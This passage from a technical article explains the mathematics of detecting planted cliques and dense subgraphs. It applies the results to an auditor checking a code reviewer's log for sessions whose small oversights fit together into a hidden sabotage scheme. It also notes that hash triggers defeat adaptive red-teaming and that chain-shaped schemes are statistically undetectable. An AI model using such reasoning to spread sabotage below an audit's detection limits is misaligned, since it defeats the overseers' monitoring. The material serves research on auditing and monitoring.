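| 2 | 250,000 | 500 | 198 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | $3 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 3 | 125,000 | 354 | 197 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 4 | 62,500 | 250 | 196 | $4 \times 10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |
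| 5 | 31,250 | 177 | 195 | $8 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

Once the auditor has guessed five members correctly, the threshold falls below the number of members left. An auditor who knows nothing about the members must choose from about $8 \times 10^{27}$ sets of five points. Any of the roughly 2.5 billion sets of five inside the clique will do, so random guessing succeeds after about $3 \times 10^{18}$ attempts on average. Most attempts take very little computation, because only one random set of five in 1,024 is fully linked and the auditor can discard the others after checking their links.

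Message passing needs one fewer guess than the spectral method, because four correct guesses lower its threshold from 607 to 152. Kunisky and Mao calculate that the best earlier combination of this kind took about $n^4$ steps for cliques of this relative size. They reduce that to about $n^{3.25}$ by handling all the guesses together in large matrix multiplications. For a million points, this cuts the number of steps from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{19}$. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, the running time falls from 12 days to half a minute.

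Neither figure predicts how long a real search would take. Running times written as powers of $n$ leave out constant factors, and the matrix multiplication methods with the best known exponents have constants so large that nobody uses them in practice. The thresholds also describe behaviour as $n$ grows without limit, so a network of 31,250 points with a clique only slightly above the threshold may behave differently.

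A clique of 200 among a million points can't be classified as inside or outside the gap on its own, because the gap is defined by how the clique size grows with $n$. If the clique is always a fifth of $\sqrt{n}$, five correct guesses are enough for a network of any size, and the running time is polynomial. But 200 is also about $n^{0.38}$. If the clique grows at that rate, a network of $10^{12}$ points has a clique of 40,000, against a threshold of a million, and the auditor needs ten correct guesses. With $10^{24}$ points, the auditor needs 19. The number of guesses is about $2\log_2(\sqrt{n}/k)$, which grows in proportion to $\log n$. The exponent in the running time grows with it, so the search is quasi-polynomial. The planted clique conjecture is that no method runs in polynomial time when the clique grows at this rate.

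### Checking, finding and certifying

A claimed clique is easy to check. A list of 200 points has 19,900 pairs, and a computer can look them all up almost instantly. Even 40 of the members would be enough to confirm the claim, using 780 lookups, because a clique that large almost never arises by chance.

Because a proposed clique is easy to check, an auditor can also take a method that finds the clique only once in a thousand runs and repeat it until an answer passes the check. The runs need to differ, so Shimizu, in a note titled *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, describes hiding the network at random positions inside a somewhat larger random one before each run. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in a paper with the same title, use reductions of this sort to prove that the main versions of the conjecture are equivalent. A polynomial-time method that only detects cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$,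 for some positive $\alpha$, would yield one that almost always finds cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha'}$, for some possibly different positive $\alpha'$. Detecting a planted clique is therefore not substantially easier than finding it, at least when the whole network is available.

A failed search is much harder to interpret than a successful one. If a fast method finds nothing, the network may contain no clique, or it may contain a clique of size 200 that the method cannot detect. An auditor who puts the probability of a planted clique of 200 at 50 percent, and then finds that the total number of links is below average, should lower that probability only to 49.4 percent. Fast methods almost never miss a clique of 10,000, so a negative result is strong evidence that nobody planted one of that size at random.

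A certificate would be better than strong evidence, because it proves that a particular network has no clique above a certain size, even if an adversary arranged the links. The spectral method can provide one, because any clique of $k$ points makes the largest eigenvalue of the table of +1s and −1s at least $k-1$. An eigenvalue of 2,000 therefore proves that no clique has more than 2,001 members. But the largest clique in a random network of this size has 33 members, and the certificate cannot rule out cliques of 34 to 2,001. Exhaustive search could, but it would require the amount of computation already described. An auditor therefore has a harder task in showing that a log contains no coordinated group than in trying to find one.

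### When every look at a link costs money

So far we have assumed that the auditor can see the whole network. In the code reviewer's log, the auditor might have to compare two sessions carefully to learn whether two oversights fit together, and may be able to do this for only a small share of the 500 billion pairs.

Rácz and Schiffer show that an auditor with unlimited computing power must inspect about $n^2/k^2$ links to detect the clique, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two random points are both members of the clique with probability $(k/n)^2$, which is one in 25 million for a clique of 200. Until the auditor inspects a pair inside the clique, every result is a coin toss whether or not the clique exists, so earlier results can't help it choose which pair to inspect next. Srivastava's hash triggers defeat adaptive red-teaming for the same reason.

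In their method for getting close to this limit, the auditor chooses about $2(n/k)\log_2 n$ points at random, inspects every pair among them, and searches for the largest clique. For $k = 200$, that means about 200,000 points, which should include about 40 members of the planted clique. The largest clique produced by chance in a sample of that size would have only about 29. The method requires about 20 billion looks, or 4 percent of all pairs. At a cent per comparison, the bill falls from five billion dollars to 200 million. Huleihel, Mazumdar and Pal (2023), in *Random Subgraph Detection Using Queries*, settled the logarithmic factors by showing that detection needs $(n^2/k^2)\log^2(n/k)$ looks, up to a constant factor.

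Using fewer points makes the computation harder. A clique of 40 in a network of 200,000 points is proportionally further below the spectral threshold than a clique of 200 in a million, so an auditor would need eight correct guesses instead of five.

Identifying all the members requires on the order of $n$ further looks, because the auditor must inspect at least one link of nearly every point to tell whether it belongs. Rácz and Schiffer take slightly more than $\log_2 n$ of the members already found and inspect their links to every other point. An outsider is linked to all of 25 given members with probability about one in 34 million, so hardly any outsiders are mistaken for members. For a clique of 200, this adds about 25 million looks to the 20 billion. For a clique of 10,000, detection needs only about 10,000 looks before logarithmic factors, while finding the whole clique needs about a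 million, so an auditor with a limited number of looks may be able to detect the clique but not recover it.

Fast methods need more looks than slow ones. Huleihel and colleagues analyse a test that picks a reference sample of points and a smaller group of candidates, then counts each candidate's links to the sample. With $m$ points in the sample, a candidate from the clique has about $mk/2n$ extra links, against a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}/2$, so the extra links stand out only if $m$ is larger than about $n^2/k^2$. The test also needs at least $n/k$ candidates to have a good chance of including a clique member. Multiplying the two gives about $n^3/k^3$ looks, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In a network of one million points, the test needs about a million looks for a clique of 10,000, a hundred times the number a slow search needs. For a clique of 200, the reference sample would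 need more than 25 million points, more than the network has, so the fast test fails even with unlimited looks.

Collecting too little data can therefore move an easy problem into the gap. A clique of 10,000 in a million points is well above the spectral threshold. If an auditor inspects only the pairs among 5,000 random points, the sample contains about 50 clique members. Chance produces cliques of only about 19 in a sample that size, so the data still hold enough information to reveal the planted clique. But the spectral threshold for 5,000 points is about 71, so the basic spectral test fails.

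Mardia, Asi and Chandrasekher (2020), in *Finding Planted Cliques in Sublinear Time*, use this observation to argue that fast methods need about $n^3/k^3$ looks. They prove that a natural class of methods that choose all their looks in advance cannot run substantially faster than that unless the planted clique conjecture is false. Their proof uses a slightly different model, in which each point joins the clique independently. Huleihel and colleagues conjecture that the limit applies to every polynomial-time method, including those that choose each look after seeing the previous answers.

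Mardia and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the whole clique once $k$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. It takes about $n^{3/2}$ steps, or a billion for a million points, which is too few to read even 1 percent of the pairs. The time falls as the clique grows until $k$ reaches $n^{2/3}$, or 10,000 here, and then levels off because the algorithm still has to examine each of the million points.

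## Why the middle regime is believed to be hard

Several of the limits described so far depend on the planted clique conjecture, which nobody has proved. Even assuming P ≠ NP does not seem to be enough to prove it. NP-hardness concerns the worst network an adversary could supply, whereas planted clique concerns a typical random one. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier results that make it unlikely that anyone can derive the conjecture from NP-hardness.

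Researchers have instead proved that particular families of algorithms fail below $\sqrt{n}$. In 2003, for example, Feige and Krauthgamer proved such a result for the Lovász–Schrijver hierarchy, a series of convex optimisation programs that take about $n^{O(d)}$ time at level $d$. They showed that level $d$ recovers only cliques of at least about $\sqrt{n/2^d}$ points. An auditor can reach the same threshold by correctly guessing $d$ of the clique's points and using the spectral method, so the hierarchy's extra computation achieves no more than guessing would. The value of such a theorem depends on how many good algorithms belong to the family and whether the task they fail at is the one that matters.

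### Methods that use only averages

Many algorithms, including gradient descent, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and simulated annealing, can be run using individual records only to compute averages. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) prove a lower bound for all such algorithms in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*. In their statistical-query model, the algorithm never sees the data. It submits a function that gives every possible record a value between 0 and 1, and it receives the function's average, with an error about as large as a random sample of $t$ records would produce. The bound is on the number of queries, so the algorithm may do unlimited computation between them.

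The model requires independent records, but the points of a network don't provide them because each link belongs to two points. Feldman and colleagues therefore use a bipartite version, with $n$ points on the left, $n$ on the right, and links only between the two sides. Each point on the left is a record, a row of $n$ bits that shows its links to the right. In most rows, every bit is a coin toss. With probability $k/n$, a row instead has a 1 in each of $k$ fixed columns and coin tosses elsewhere. When $n$ is a million and $k = 200$, there are about 200 rows of this second kind, and they form a block of 1s in the 200 fixed columns.

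For $k = 200$, a planted column has 50.01 percent 1s, compared with 50 percent in the others. Detecting this difference takes about $n^2/k^2$ rows, or 25 million, and the data contain only a million. For $k = 1{,}000$, a million rows are about enough, so the threshold is again $\sqrt{n}$.

A different query returns the fraction of rows in which 20 chosen columns all contain a 1. If all 20 are planted, this happens in about one row in 5,000, roughly twice as often as when only 19 are. About 125,000 rows are enough to tell the two cases apart, but there are $4 \times 10^{101}$ sets of 20 columns to try. Feldman and colleagues prove that no other choice of queries does fundamentally better. If $k$ is at most $n^{1/2-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, any algorithm in the model needs $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ queries, even if the answers are as accurate as a sample of $n^{1+\delta}$ rows would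 give.

The proof measures how much the possible planted distributions have in common. For two sets of planted columns, $S$ and $T$, the correlation is

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2\left(2^{|S\cap T|}-1\right),$$

which is zero unless the sets overlap. Two random sets of 200 columns out of a million share 0.04 columns on average. A query that would expose one planted set is therefore useless against nearly all the others, and the algorithm needs a huge number of queries to cover them.

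The bipartite problem is at least as hard as ordinary planted clique, so a lower bound for the bipartite problem does not automatically apply to planted clique. The bound is still evidence that planted clique is hard, because the known algorithms for planted clique adapt easily to the bipartite version, and a new one probably would too. It is less certain that hardness in the statistical-query model indicates hardness for fast algorithms in general. Wein notes that for some other problems, fast algorithms with direct access to the data need much less of it than any statistical-query method.

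### Sum-of-squares and certificates

Sum-of-squares (SoS) algorithms have direct access to the whole network and search for a proof that it contains no clique of size $k$. At degree $d$ they take about $n^{O(d)}$ time, and they can prove more as $d$ increases.

Let $x_i$ be 1 if point $i$ is in the clique and 0 if it is not. If the network did contain cliques of size $k$, someone could pick one of them at random, and every product of these variables would have an expected value. For $x_i$ it would be the chance that point $i$ is in the chosen clique, and for $x_ix_j$ the chance that both points are. The expected values would have to obey certain rules:

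- The value of $x_ix_j$ is zero if points $i$ and $j$ have no link.
- The values of all the $x_i$ add up to $k$.
- The expected value of a square, such as $(x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3)^2$, is never negative.

A degree-$d$ algorithm searches for a pseudo-expectation, which is a table of numbers, one for each product of up to $d$ variables, that obeys the rules. If no such table exists, the algorithm has proved that the network has no clique of size $k$, but finding one is inconclusive because the numbers may not come from any real clique.

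For degree 2 it is easy to write down a table that works. The one here is a slight variant of an example that Barak and colleagues give. Every $x_i$ gets the value $k/n$, and $x_ix_j$ gets $2(k/n)^2$ if the two points share a link and zero otherwise. The only rule this table might break is the one about squares. That rule holds as long as $k/n$ exceeds $(k/n)^2 \times 2\sqrt{n}$, where $2\sqrt{n}$ is the size of the extreme eigenvalues of a random table of +1s and −1s, so $k$ has to be below $\sqrt{n}/2$. In a random network of a million points, degree 2 therefore cannot rule out a clique of nearly 500, although the largest clique has 33 members.

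Higher degrees require a better table. The one that Feige and Krauthgamer used gives the same value to all cliques of the same size, and zero to all other groups of points. At degree 4 it breaks the rule about squares once $k$ is well above $n^{1/3}$, because it doesn't account for weak clues. For example, a point with more links than average is slightly more likely to belong to a planted clique. Researchers corrected the table by hand for degree 4, but degree 6 needed too many corrections, and each one led to new violations.

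Barak and colleagues replaced these repairs with a general principle called pseudo-calibration. In their description, Alice draws a network with a planted clique and sends it to Bob, who has to state the probability that point 17 is in the clique. With unlimited time, Bob finds the clique and answers 0 or 1. With little time, he can answer $k/n$ for every point and be right on average, or do better by counting the point's links. Pseudo-calibration requires a table like the one Bob would produce in a hurry. A simple formula computes the table from the network, and the table is right on average for every simple question. Barak and colleagues then apply the formula to a purely random network as though it contained a clique.

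To make this precise, let $T$ be a small set of pairs of points and $\chi_T$ the product of their entries in the table of +1s and −1s. The average of the pseudo-expectation of $x_S$ times $\chi_T$ over random networks has to equal the average of the true $x_S$ times $\chi_T$ over planted networks, where $x_S$ is the product of the variables in $S$. As *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) shows in a short example, the planted average is easy to work out. Entries outside the clique average to zero, so the product contributes only when every point in $S$ and $T$ is a member. The result is

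$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[x_S] = \sum_T \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{|V(T)\cup S|}\chi_T,$$

where $V(T)$ is the set of points that appear in $T$ and the sum stops at some maximum number of points. For a single point, the terms that involve only its own links give

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1+\frac{k}{n}(\text{links}-\text{missing links})\right).$$

With $k = 200$ and a million points, having 500 more links than average raises a point's probability from 0.020 percent to 0.024 percent, which is close to what Bayes' rule gives.

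Most of the paper goes into proving that this table obeys the rule about squares. The theorem is that, for a random network, degree-$d$ SoS almost always fails to rule out a clique of size

$$n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$$

for some constant $c$. For any fixed degree this approaches $\sqrt{n}$ on the scale of powers of $n$, and it still does so for degrees that grow more slowly than $\log n$. Before this result, some fixed degree might have been able to find cliques as small as $n^{0.01}$. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of a million points. If $c$ were 1 (with logarithms to base 2), the formula would give a clique of about two points at degree 4.

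The theorem concerns refutation, certifying that a clique is absent. A fast refutation method would also provide a fast detection method, but the converse does not necessarily hold, so detection could in principle be easy while refutation is hard. Barak and colleagues also conclude that a test based on the largest clique that SoS cannot rule out fails to detect the planted one. They further conclude that when a clique is present, a valid table exists that uses only the random part of the network and carries no information about the clique's members. Wein adds that their proof contains a lower bound for detection by low-degree polynomials, which the main theorem does not mention.

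### Low-degree polynomials

Counting links amounts to evaluating a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of the network's table, and counting triangles takes a polynomial of degree 3. The low-degree method asks how well any polynomial $f$ of degree at most $D$ can separate the planted distribution $P$ from the null distribution $Q$. The low-degree advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D} = \max_f \frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}},$$

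the largest shift in a polynomial's average that the planted structure can cause, measured in null standard deviations. If it stays bounded as $n$ grows, no polynomial of that degree separates the two distributions reliably.

For planted clique the calculation is short. Under the null, the products $\chi_T$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the squared advantage is the sum of their squared averages under the planted distribution. If each point joins the clique independently with probability $k/n$, the average of $\chi_T$ is $(k/n)^v$, where $v$ is the number of points in $T$. There are about $n^v/v!$ ways to choose $v$ points and some number $g_v$ of ways to draw a pattern of links that touches them all. Together, the patterns on $v$ points contribute about

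$$\frac{g_v}{v!}\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^v.$$

The threshold at $\sqrt{n}$ comes from the factor $k^2/n$. Below $\sqrt{n}$, each extra point makes the last factor smaller, and above it, each extra point makes it larger. For a million points, the contributions to the squared advantage are:

| Points in the pattern | Ways to draw it | Clique of 200 | Clique of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0008 | 8 |
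| 3 | 4 | 0.00004 | 43 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.000004 | 437 |
| 8 | $3 \times 10^{8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 12 | $7 \times 10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 16 | $1 \times 10^{36}$ | 2.7 | $3 \times 10^{32}$ |

The two-point pattern is the total number of links, and its contribution of 0.0008 is the square of the shift of 0.03 standard deviations that a clique of 200 causes. Contributions fall as patterns grow to about eight points. After that, the number of ways to draw a pattern grows faster than the $k^2/n$ factor shrinks its contribution, and patterns on 16 points would be informative. But these have up to 120 links each and about $5 \times 10^{82}$ possible locations, so using them would be close to exhaustive search.

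Wein gives the general result that if $k$ grows like $n^a$ with $a$ below 1/2, no polynomial of degree well below $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ separates the two distributions even weakly. Polynomials of such low degree also fail at recovery, because they estimate whether a given point is a member hardly better than the constant guess $k/n$. The bound could not be much stronger, because exhaustive search for a clique of order $\log n$ points should correspond to a polynomial of degree about $\log^2 n$, the number of links in such a clique.

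Theorists treat degrees slightly above $\log n$ as a stand-in for polynomial time. A polynomial of fixed degree can be evaluated in polynomial time, but the converse, that low-degree polynomials can match any polynomial-time algorithm, is a heuristic based on the algorithms they can imitate. For instance, the sum of the $2m$-th powers of a table's eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree $2m$, and the largest eigenvalue dominates that sum once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $\log n$. Low-degree polynomials can imitate most spectral methods in this way. Wein lists dozens of problems in which the degree a polynomial needs matches the performance of the best known algorithms. Nagda and Raghavendra's theorem on counting links makes the match exact for planted clique, but it assumes the planted clique conjecture, so it isn't evidence for that conjecture.

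### Easy problems that look hard

These frameworks sometimes classify an easy problem as hard. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown bits and 5,000 equations, each giving the parity (odd or even) of the sum of three of the bits. In the null case the parities are random, and in the planted case they all match one hidden assignment of the bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, distinguishes the two cases almost instantly, because equations with random parities practically never have a solution. Yet SoS, statistical queries and low-degree polynomials fail until the number of equations reaches about $n^{3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of bits. That is roughly 32,000 equations here, ignoring constant factors.

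Elimination works only if the equations are exact. It adds many equations together, and if 1 percent of them are wrong, a sum of 100 is wrong 43 percent of the time. Researchers believe that no fast algorithm can solve the noisy version until the number of equations reaches about $n^{3/2}$, so the frameworks seem to be right about it.

Lattice methods are another exception. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm looks for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It can find a hidden vector of +1s and −1s in a random $d$-dimensional subspace of $n$-dimensional space for any $d$ up to $n-1$, whereas low-degree polynomials succeed only when $d$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$. In 2022 Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna used lattice methods to outperform SoS on a noiseless clustering problem. A small amount of noise makes these methods fail too.

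This matters for planted clique because, as Wein notes, it is also a noiseless problem: every pair of clique members has a link. If fresh coin tosses replaced 1 percent of all links, a clique of 200 would lose about 100 of its 19,900 links and become a very dense group instead. An argument that applies only to noisy problems therefore cannot rule out a fragile method that relies on the clique being complete, although nobody has found one.

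### Two disproofs of the low-degree conjecture

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed a general conjecture based on the successes of the low-degree method. It applies when the null data are independent coin tosses and relabelling the points doesn't change the planted distribution. Hopkins conjectured that if the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some $c > 0$, no polynomial-time test can reliably detect the planted structure after fresh coin tosses replace a small fixed share of the links. He included the noise to exclude elimination and lattice methods, and the relabelling condition to exclude tests that look for structure in known positions. Under a broader version of the conjecture, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree $D$, detection takes about $n^D$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

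Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues disproved the broader version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (May 2025). They hide the values of a random polynomial in the links, much as Reed–Solomon codes protect data against errors. Any set of links up to a size close to $n$ looks exactly like coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero up to that degree, and the conjecture predicts a nearly exponential running time. But a decoding algorithm finds the polynomial in $n^{O(\log n)}$ time despite the noise. The algorithm takes this long because the relabelling hides about $\log n$ special points, which it must find by trial and error.

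Buhai and colleagues also give an example in which the largest eigenvalue of a table reveals the planted structure but polynomials of degree up to about $n^{1/3}$ do not. The example falls outside the conjecture because the table's entries are not independent under the null distribution, but it weakens the usual argument that low-degree polynomials cover spectral methods.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version as well. In Mao's construction, each point has a hidden string of bits, and a single random algebraic rule determines from two points' strings whether they share a link. No small group of strings has a linear relation, so any set of up to about $(\log n)^{r-1}$ links is exactly as random as coin tosses, where $r$ can be any fixed whole number from 3 upwards. Polynomials up to that degree therefore have zero advantage.

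Mao's test goes as follows:

1. Choose a multiple of $\log n$ points as anchors, and $\sqrt{n}$ other points.
2. For each of the other points, write its links to the anchors as a column of 0s and 1s.
3. Lengthen each column by adding the products of groups of its entries, up to a certain group size.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether any column is a combination of others.

In a random network, the columns are almost certainly independent. In the planted network, the columns untouched by noise lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are columns, so some of them must be combinations of others. Enough columns are untouched because they start out short. With 50 anchors and fresh coin tosses for 1 percent of the links, about 60 percent of the columns are untouched. The test takes $O(n^2)$ time, about as long as reading the network. Mao arrived at the construction and the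 test in discussions with GPT 5.6, and used GPT 6 to make the test faster.

The two disproofs refute the general rule that, under Hopkins's conditions, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of every fast algorithm. The theorem that low-degree polynomials fail on planted clique below $\sqrt{n}$ still holds, and the disproofs provide no way to find a clique. Both counterexamples rely on an algebraic rule that governs the whole network, whereas a planted clique of 200 changes only the links among its members and leaves the rest random. Mao's test, applied to a million points with 50 anchors, would examine 1,050 points, including 0.2 clique members on average. Buhai and colleagues still regard a vanishing advantage as possible evidence of hardness, though evidence that needs more care. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast test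 can detect despite noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem.

*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that in some cases a vanishing low-degree advantage does rule out detection by any test, after a constant amount of noise. The paper considers sparse random networks, in which the average point has a fixed number $c$ of links, with a copy of some fixed pattern added at random. The pattern must be sufficiently tree-like, meaning that its treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and $k-1$ for a clique of $k$ points, is small compared with $D/\log n$. If $c$ is at most 1, the result holds for every pattern, provided that $D$ grows faster than $\log n$. For large $c$, some condition on the pattern is necessary, because there are patterns that polynomials of degree $(\log n)^2$ miss and a slow test still detects.

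The theorem does not cover a clique in a network where half of all links are present, and no theorem with the same conclusion could. Even after noise is added, an exhaustive search would find a group of 200 points with almost all of its links present, because such a group almost never arises by chance.

### The planted clique conjecture on its own

The planted clique conjecture is older than the low-degree conjecture and does not follow from it. Part of the evidence for it is that people have searched for a better algorithm since the 1990s without finding one. Hirahara and Shimizu's equivalence theorem strengthens this evidence by showing how little an algorithm would have to achieve to refute the conjecture. For cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$, it would only have to succeed on one network in $n^{100}$, or find slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ of the members. Conversely, to prove the conjecture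 it would be enough to show that every fast algorithm fails with some exponentially small probability.

One of the equivalent statements does not involve random networks. Describing a network of a million points takes about 500 billion bits. If the network contains a clique of 200, the description can leave out the 19,900 links inside the clique, but it needs about 2,700 bits to name the members, so it saves only about 17,000 bits. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no fast algorithm can find the clique in every network that has one and whose description cannot be made much shorter than this. If the claim also covered networks with shorter descriptions, it would follow from the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

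The exact wording of a hardness assumption matters. A paper on average-case complexity assumed that no fast test could beat guessing by more than $1/n$. Counting links beats guessing by about $k^2/n$, so the assumption was false and the paper's results no longer held. Hirahara and Shimizu show how to repair them with a weaker assumption.

Refutation is outside this group of equivalent statements. Hirahara and Shimizu prove that several versions of the refutation problem are equivalent to one another, but nobody knows how to turn a method that finds cliques into one that certifies their absence. Refutation could therefore remain hard even if the planted clique conjecture is false.

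As of early December 2026, no one has proved or disproved the conjecture. The AI-generated results of that autumn overturned the exponential-time hypothesis but do not appear to address planted clique, and in November Chen and Li still listed it among the problems whose threshold the low-degree method predicts correctly. However, three decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence of hardness than they used to be, because almost all were made without AI systems like those that helped Mao.

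## Harm that shows only across many records

The planted clique problem assumes that every two members of the hidden group are linked. Comparisons of real sessions would not be that reliable. Two flaws from the same scheme may look unrelated because they connect only through a third, and two innocent oversights may fit together by accident. Theorists cover this case with a model in which members of the hidden group are only more densely linked to each other than the rest of the network is.

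### From a log to a network

To build the network of sessions from a real log, an auditor needs a rule that decides which pairs to link:

1. For each session, note what its oversight would give an attacker, such as a way to send unchecked input.
2. Write a rule that takes two of these notes and answers yes or no to whether one attacker could use both oversights, and link every pair for which the answer is yes.
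3. Apply the rule to random pairs, to learn how often unrelated sessions share a link. The scheme is so small that practically every pair in the sample is unrelated.

The last step gives the outside density $q$. The inside density $p$ is the share of pairs within the scheme that have a link. It is harder to estimate because the auditor has no known scheme to measure. The auditor could write a fake scheme and measure the share of its pairs that the rule links.

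In *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs*, Hajek, Wu and Xu (2014) call this model a planted dense subgraph. Each pair of points gets a link independently, with probability $p$ if both points are in the group and $q$ otherwise. Planted clique is the special case with $p = 1$ and $q = 1/2$.

### Impossible, hard and easy groups

The statistical threshold again comes from counting. There are at most $(en/k)^k$ groups of $k$ points, and chance gives a particular group density $p$ with probability of about $e^{-D\,k(k-1)/2}$, where

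$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measures how different the two link rates are. Chance therefore stops producing groups this dense once

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\,D > \ln\frac{en}{k}.$$

Above that size, a scan of every possible group detects the planted one. For fast methods, two other quantities matter. The group raises the total number of links by

$$\frac{k^2(p-q)}{n\sqrt{2q(1-q)}}$$

standard deviations, and the spectral method works once its signal strength

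$$\frac{k(p-q)}{\sqrt{nq(1-q)}}$$

exceeds 1. For groups smaller than $\sqrt n$, *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) reports a rough limit for fast tests in general: low-degree polynomials fail when $p$ is well below $q^{\log_n k}$. For 200 sessions in a million, the exponent is 0.38.

Suppose the rule links 10 percent of the pairs within the scheme. What happens to the 200 sessions then depends on how often it links unrelated ones:

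| Unrelated pairs linked | Smallest group a full scan can detect | Rough low-degree limit on p | Spectral strength | The 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 790 | 32% | 0.05 | impossible |
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 17% | 0.18 | hard |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 7% | 0.63 | borderline |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 3% | 2.0 | easy |

The total number of links doesn't help in any row, since it never changes by as much as 0.3 standard deviations. In the "hard" row, guessing members doesn't help either, although it helped with cliques. If the auditor guesses one member correctly and keeps only the sessions linked to it, about 10,000 outsiders and only 20 of the other members remain, and the spectral strength is still 0.18.

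Hajek and colleagues map the whole range for the case where $p$ is a fixed multiple of $q$. With $q$ at 1 in 100 and $n$ at a million, their formulas give a hard range of groups of roughly 100 to 3,000, ignoring constant factors. The range narrows as links become rarer. Once $q$ falls below $n^{-2/3}$, which is 1 in 10,000 here, the hard range disappears and counting all the links is as good as any test.

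The same three regimes appear when an auditor keeps a similarity score for each pair instead of a yes or no. Ma and Wu (2015) show this in *Computational Barriers in Minimax Submatrix Detection* for scores with normally distributed noise. For a group of 200 in a million, an exhaustive test needs scores between members to be about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the rest. Their fast test for groups this small looks for single scores that stand out, and needs a difference of about 7 standard deviations. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no fast test can improve on that by more than slowly growing factors.

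### What a reduction proves about a log

The evidence that these ranges are hard comes partly from reductions. Hajek and colleagues take a network that may contain a planted clique and turn it, in polynomial time, into a larger and sparser one. A purely random network becomes exactly a random network of density $q$, while one with a planted clique becomes a network that looks almost exactly like one with a planted dense subgraph. A fast test for dense groups would therefore also detect planted cliques. The proof assumes the planted clique conjecture for every constant link density up to one half, and nobody has shown that this follows from the usual version.

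The result applies to typical draws from one specified random background as $n$ grows. A fast tool that could find any group in the hard range, whatever the log, would refute the planted clique conjecture. But the code reviewer's log is a single data set of fixed size, and its links come from real software. No known reduction turns planted cliques into code review logs, and groups in this log could be easy to find because real oversights have regularities that coin tosses lack.

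### The shape of the group

A scheme may link its flaws in a chain, where each flaw gives an attacker what the next one requires, instead of linking every flaw to every other. Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, work out which shapes can produce a gap when $p$ and $q$ are constants. The answer depends on the density of the shape's densest part, where density is the number of links divided by the number of points. A gap can occur only if this density is at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of points. A clique of 200 points has a density of 99.5, and the logarithm of 200 is about 5. A chain of any length has a density below 1.

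If any test can detect a sparse shape, a simple one can. One simple test counts all the links, and it succeeds once the number of planted links is well above $n$. Another looks for the point with the most links, and it succeeds once the square of the largest number of planted links at one point is well above $n$. In a network where half of all pairs share a link, a flaw linked to 10,000 others by planting would have about 5,000 more links than expected by chance, or ten standard deviations. A chain of 200 is far below both limits, and no amount of computation could detect it, because a random network already contains many such chains.

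Thick chains, in which each flaw connects to the nearest $\Delta$ flaws on either side, fall between chains and cliques. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* finds a gap for thick chains in the version with scores. For a short chain in a large log, an exhaustive test needs a score difference on the order of $1/\sqrt\Delta$, while fast tests need a difference on the order of 1. The gap therefore grows with the thickness of the chain. If each flaw in a scheme fits with only a few others, the difficulty of detecting the scheme comes less from limits on computation and more from a lack of evidence.

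The same paper asks what changes if the log contains several separate schemes. With $\gamma$ cliques of $k$ points each, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest detectable score differences are

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt k},\ \frac{n}{\gamma k^2}\right)\ \text{by any test},\qquad \min\left(1,\ \frac{n}{\gamma k^2}\right)\ \text{by fast tests}.$$

The second expression in each pair comes from averaging all the scores, which works better as the number of schemes grows. For schemes of 200 sessions in a log of a million, averaging starts to help fast tests at about 25 schemes. At about 350 schemes, or 70,000 sessions, it matches the exhaustive scan and the gap closes. The fast-test threshold depends on the assumption that the low-degree method correctly predicts hardness for this kind of problem. The paper argues that recent counterexamples to the general low-degree conjecture do not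 obviously apply to this kind of problem.

### Knowing that a group exists without finding it

A test that averages over all the data does not show where the schemes are. The thresholds for detection and recovery are the same for planted clique, but they can be far apart for dense subgraphs.

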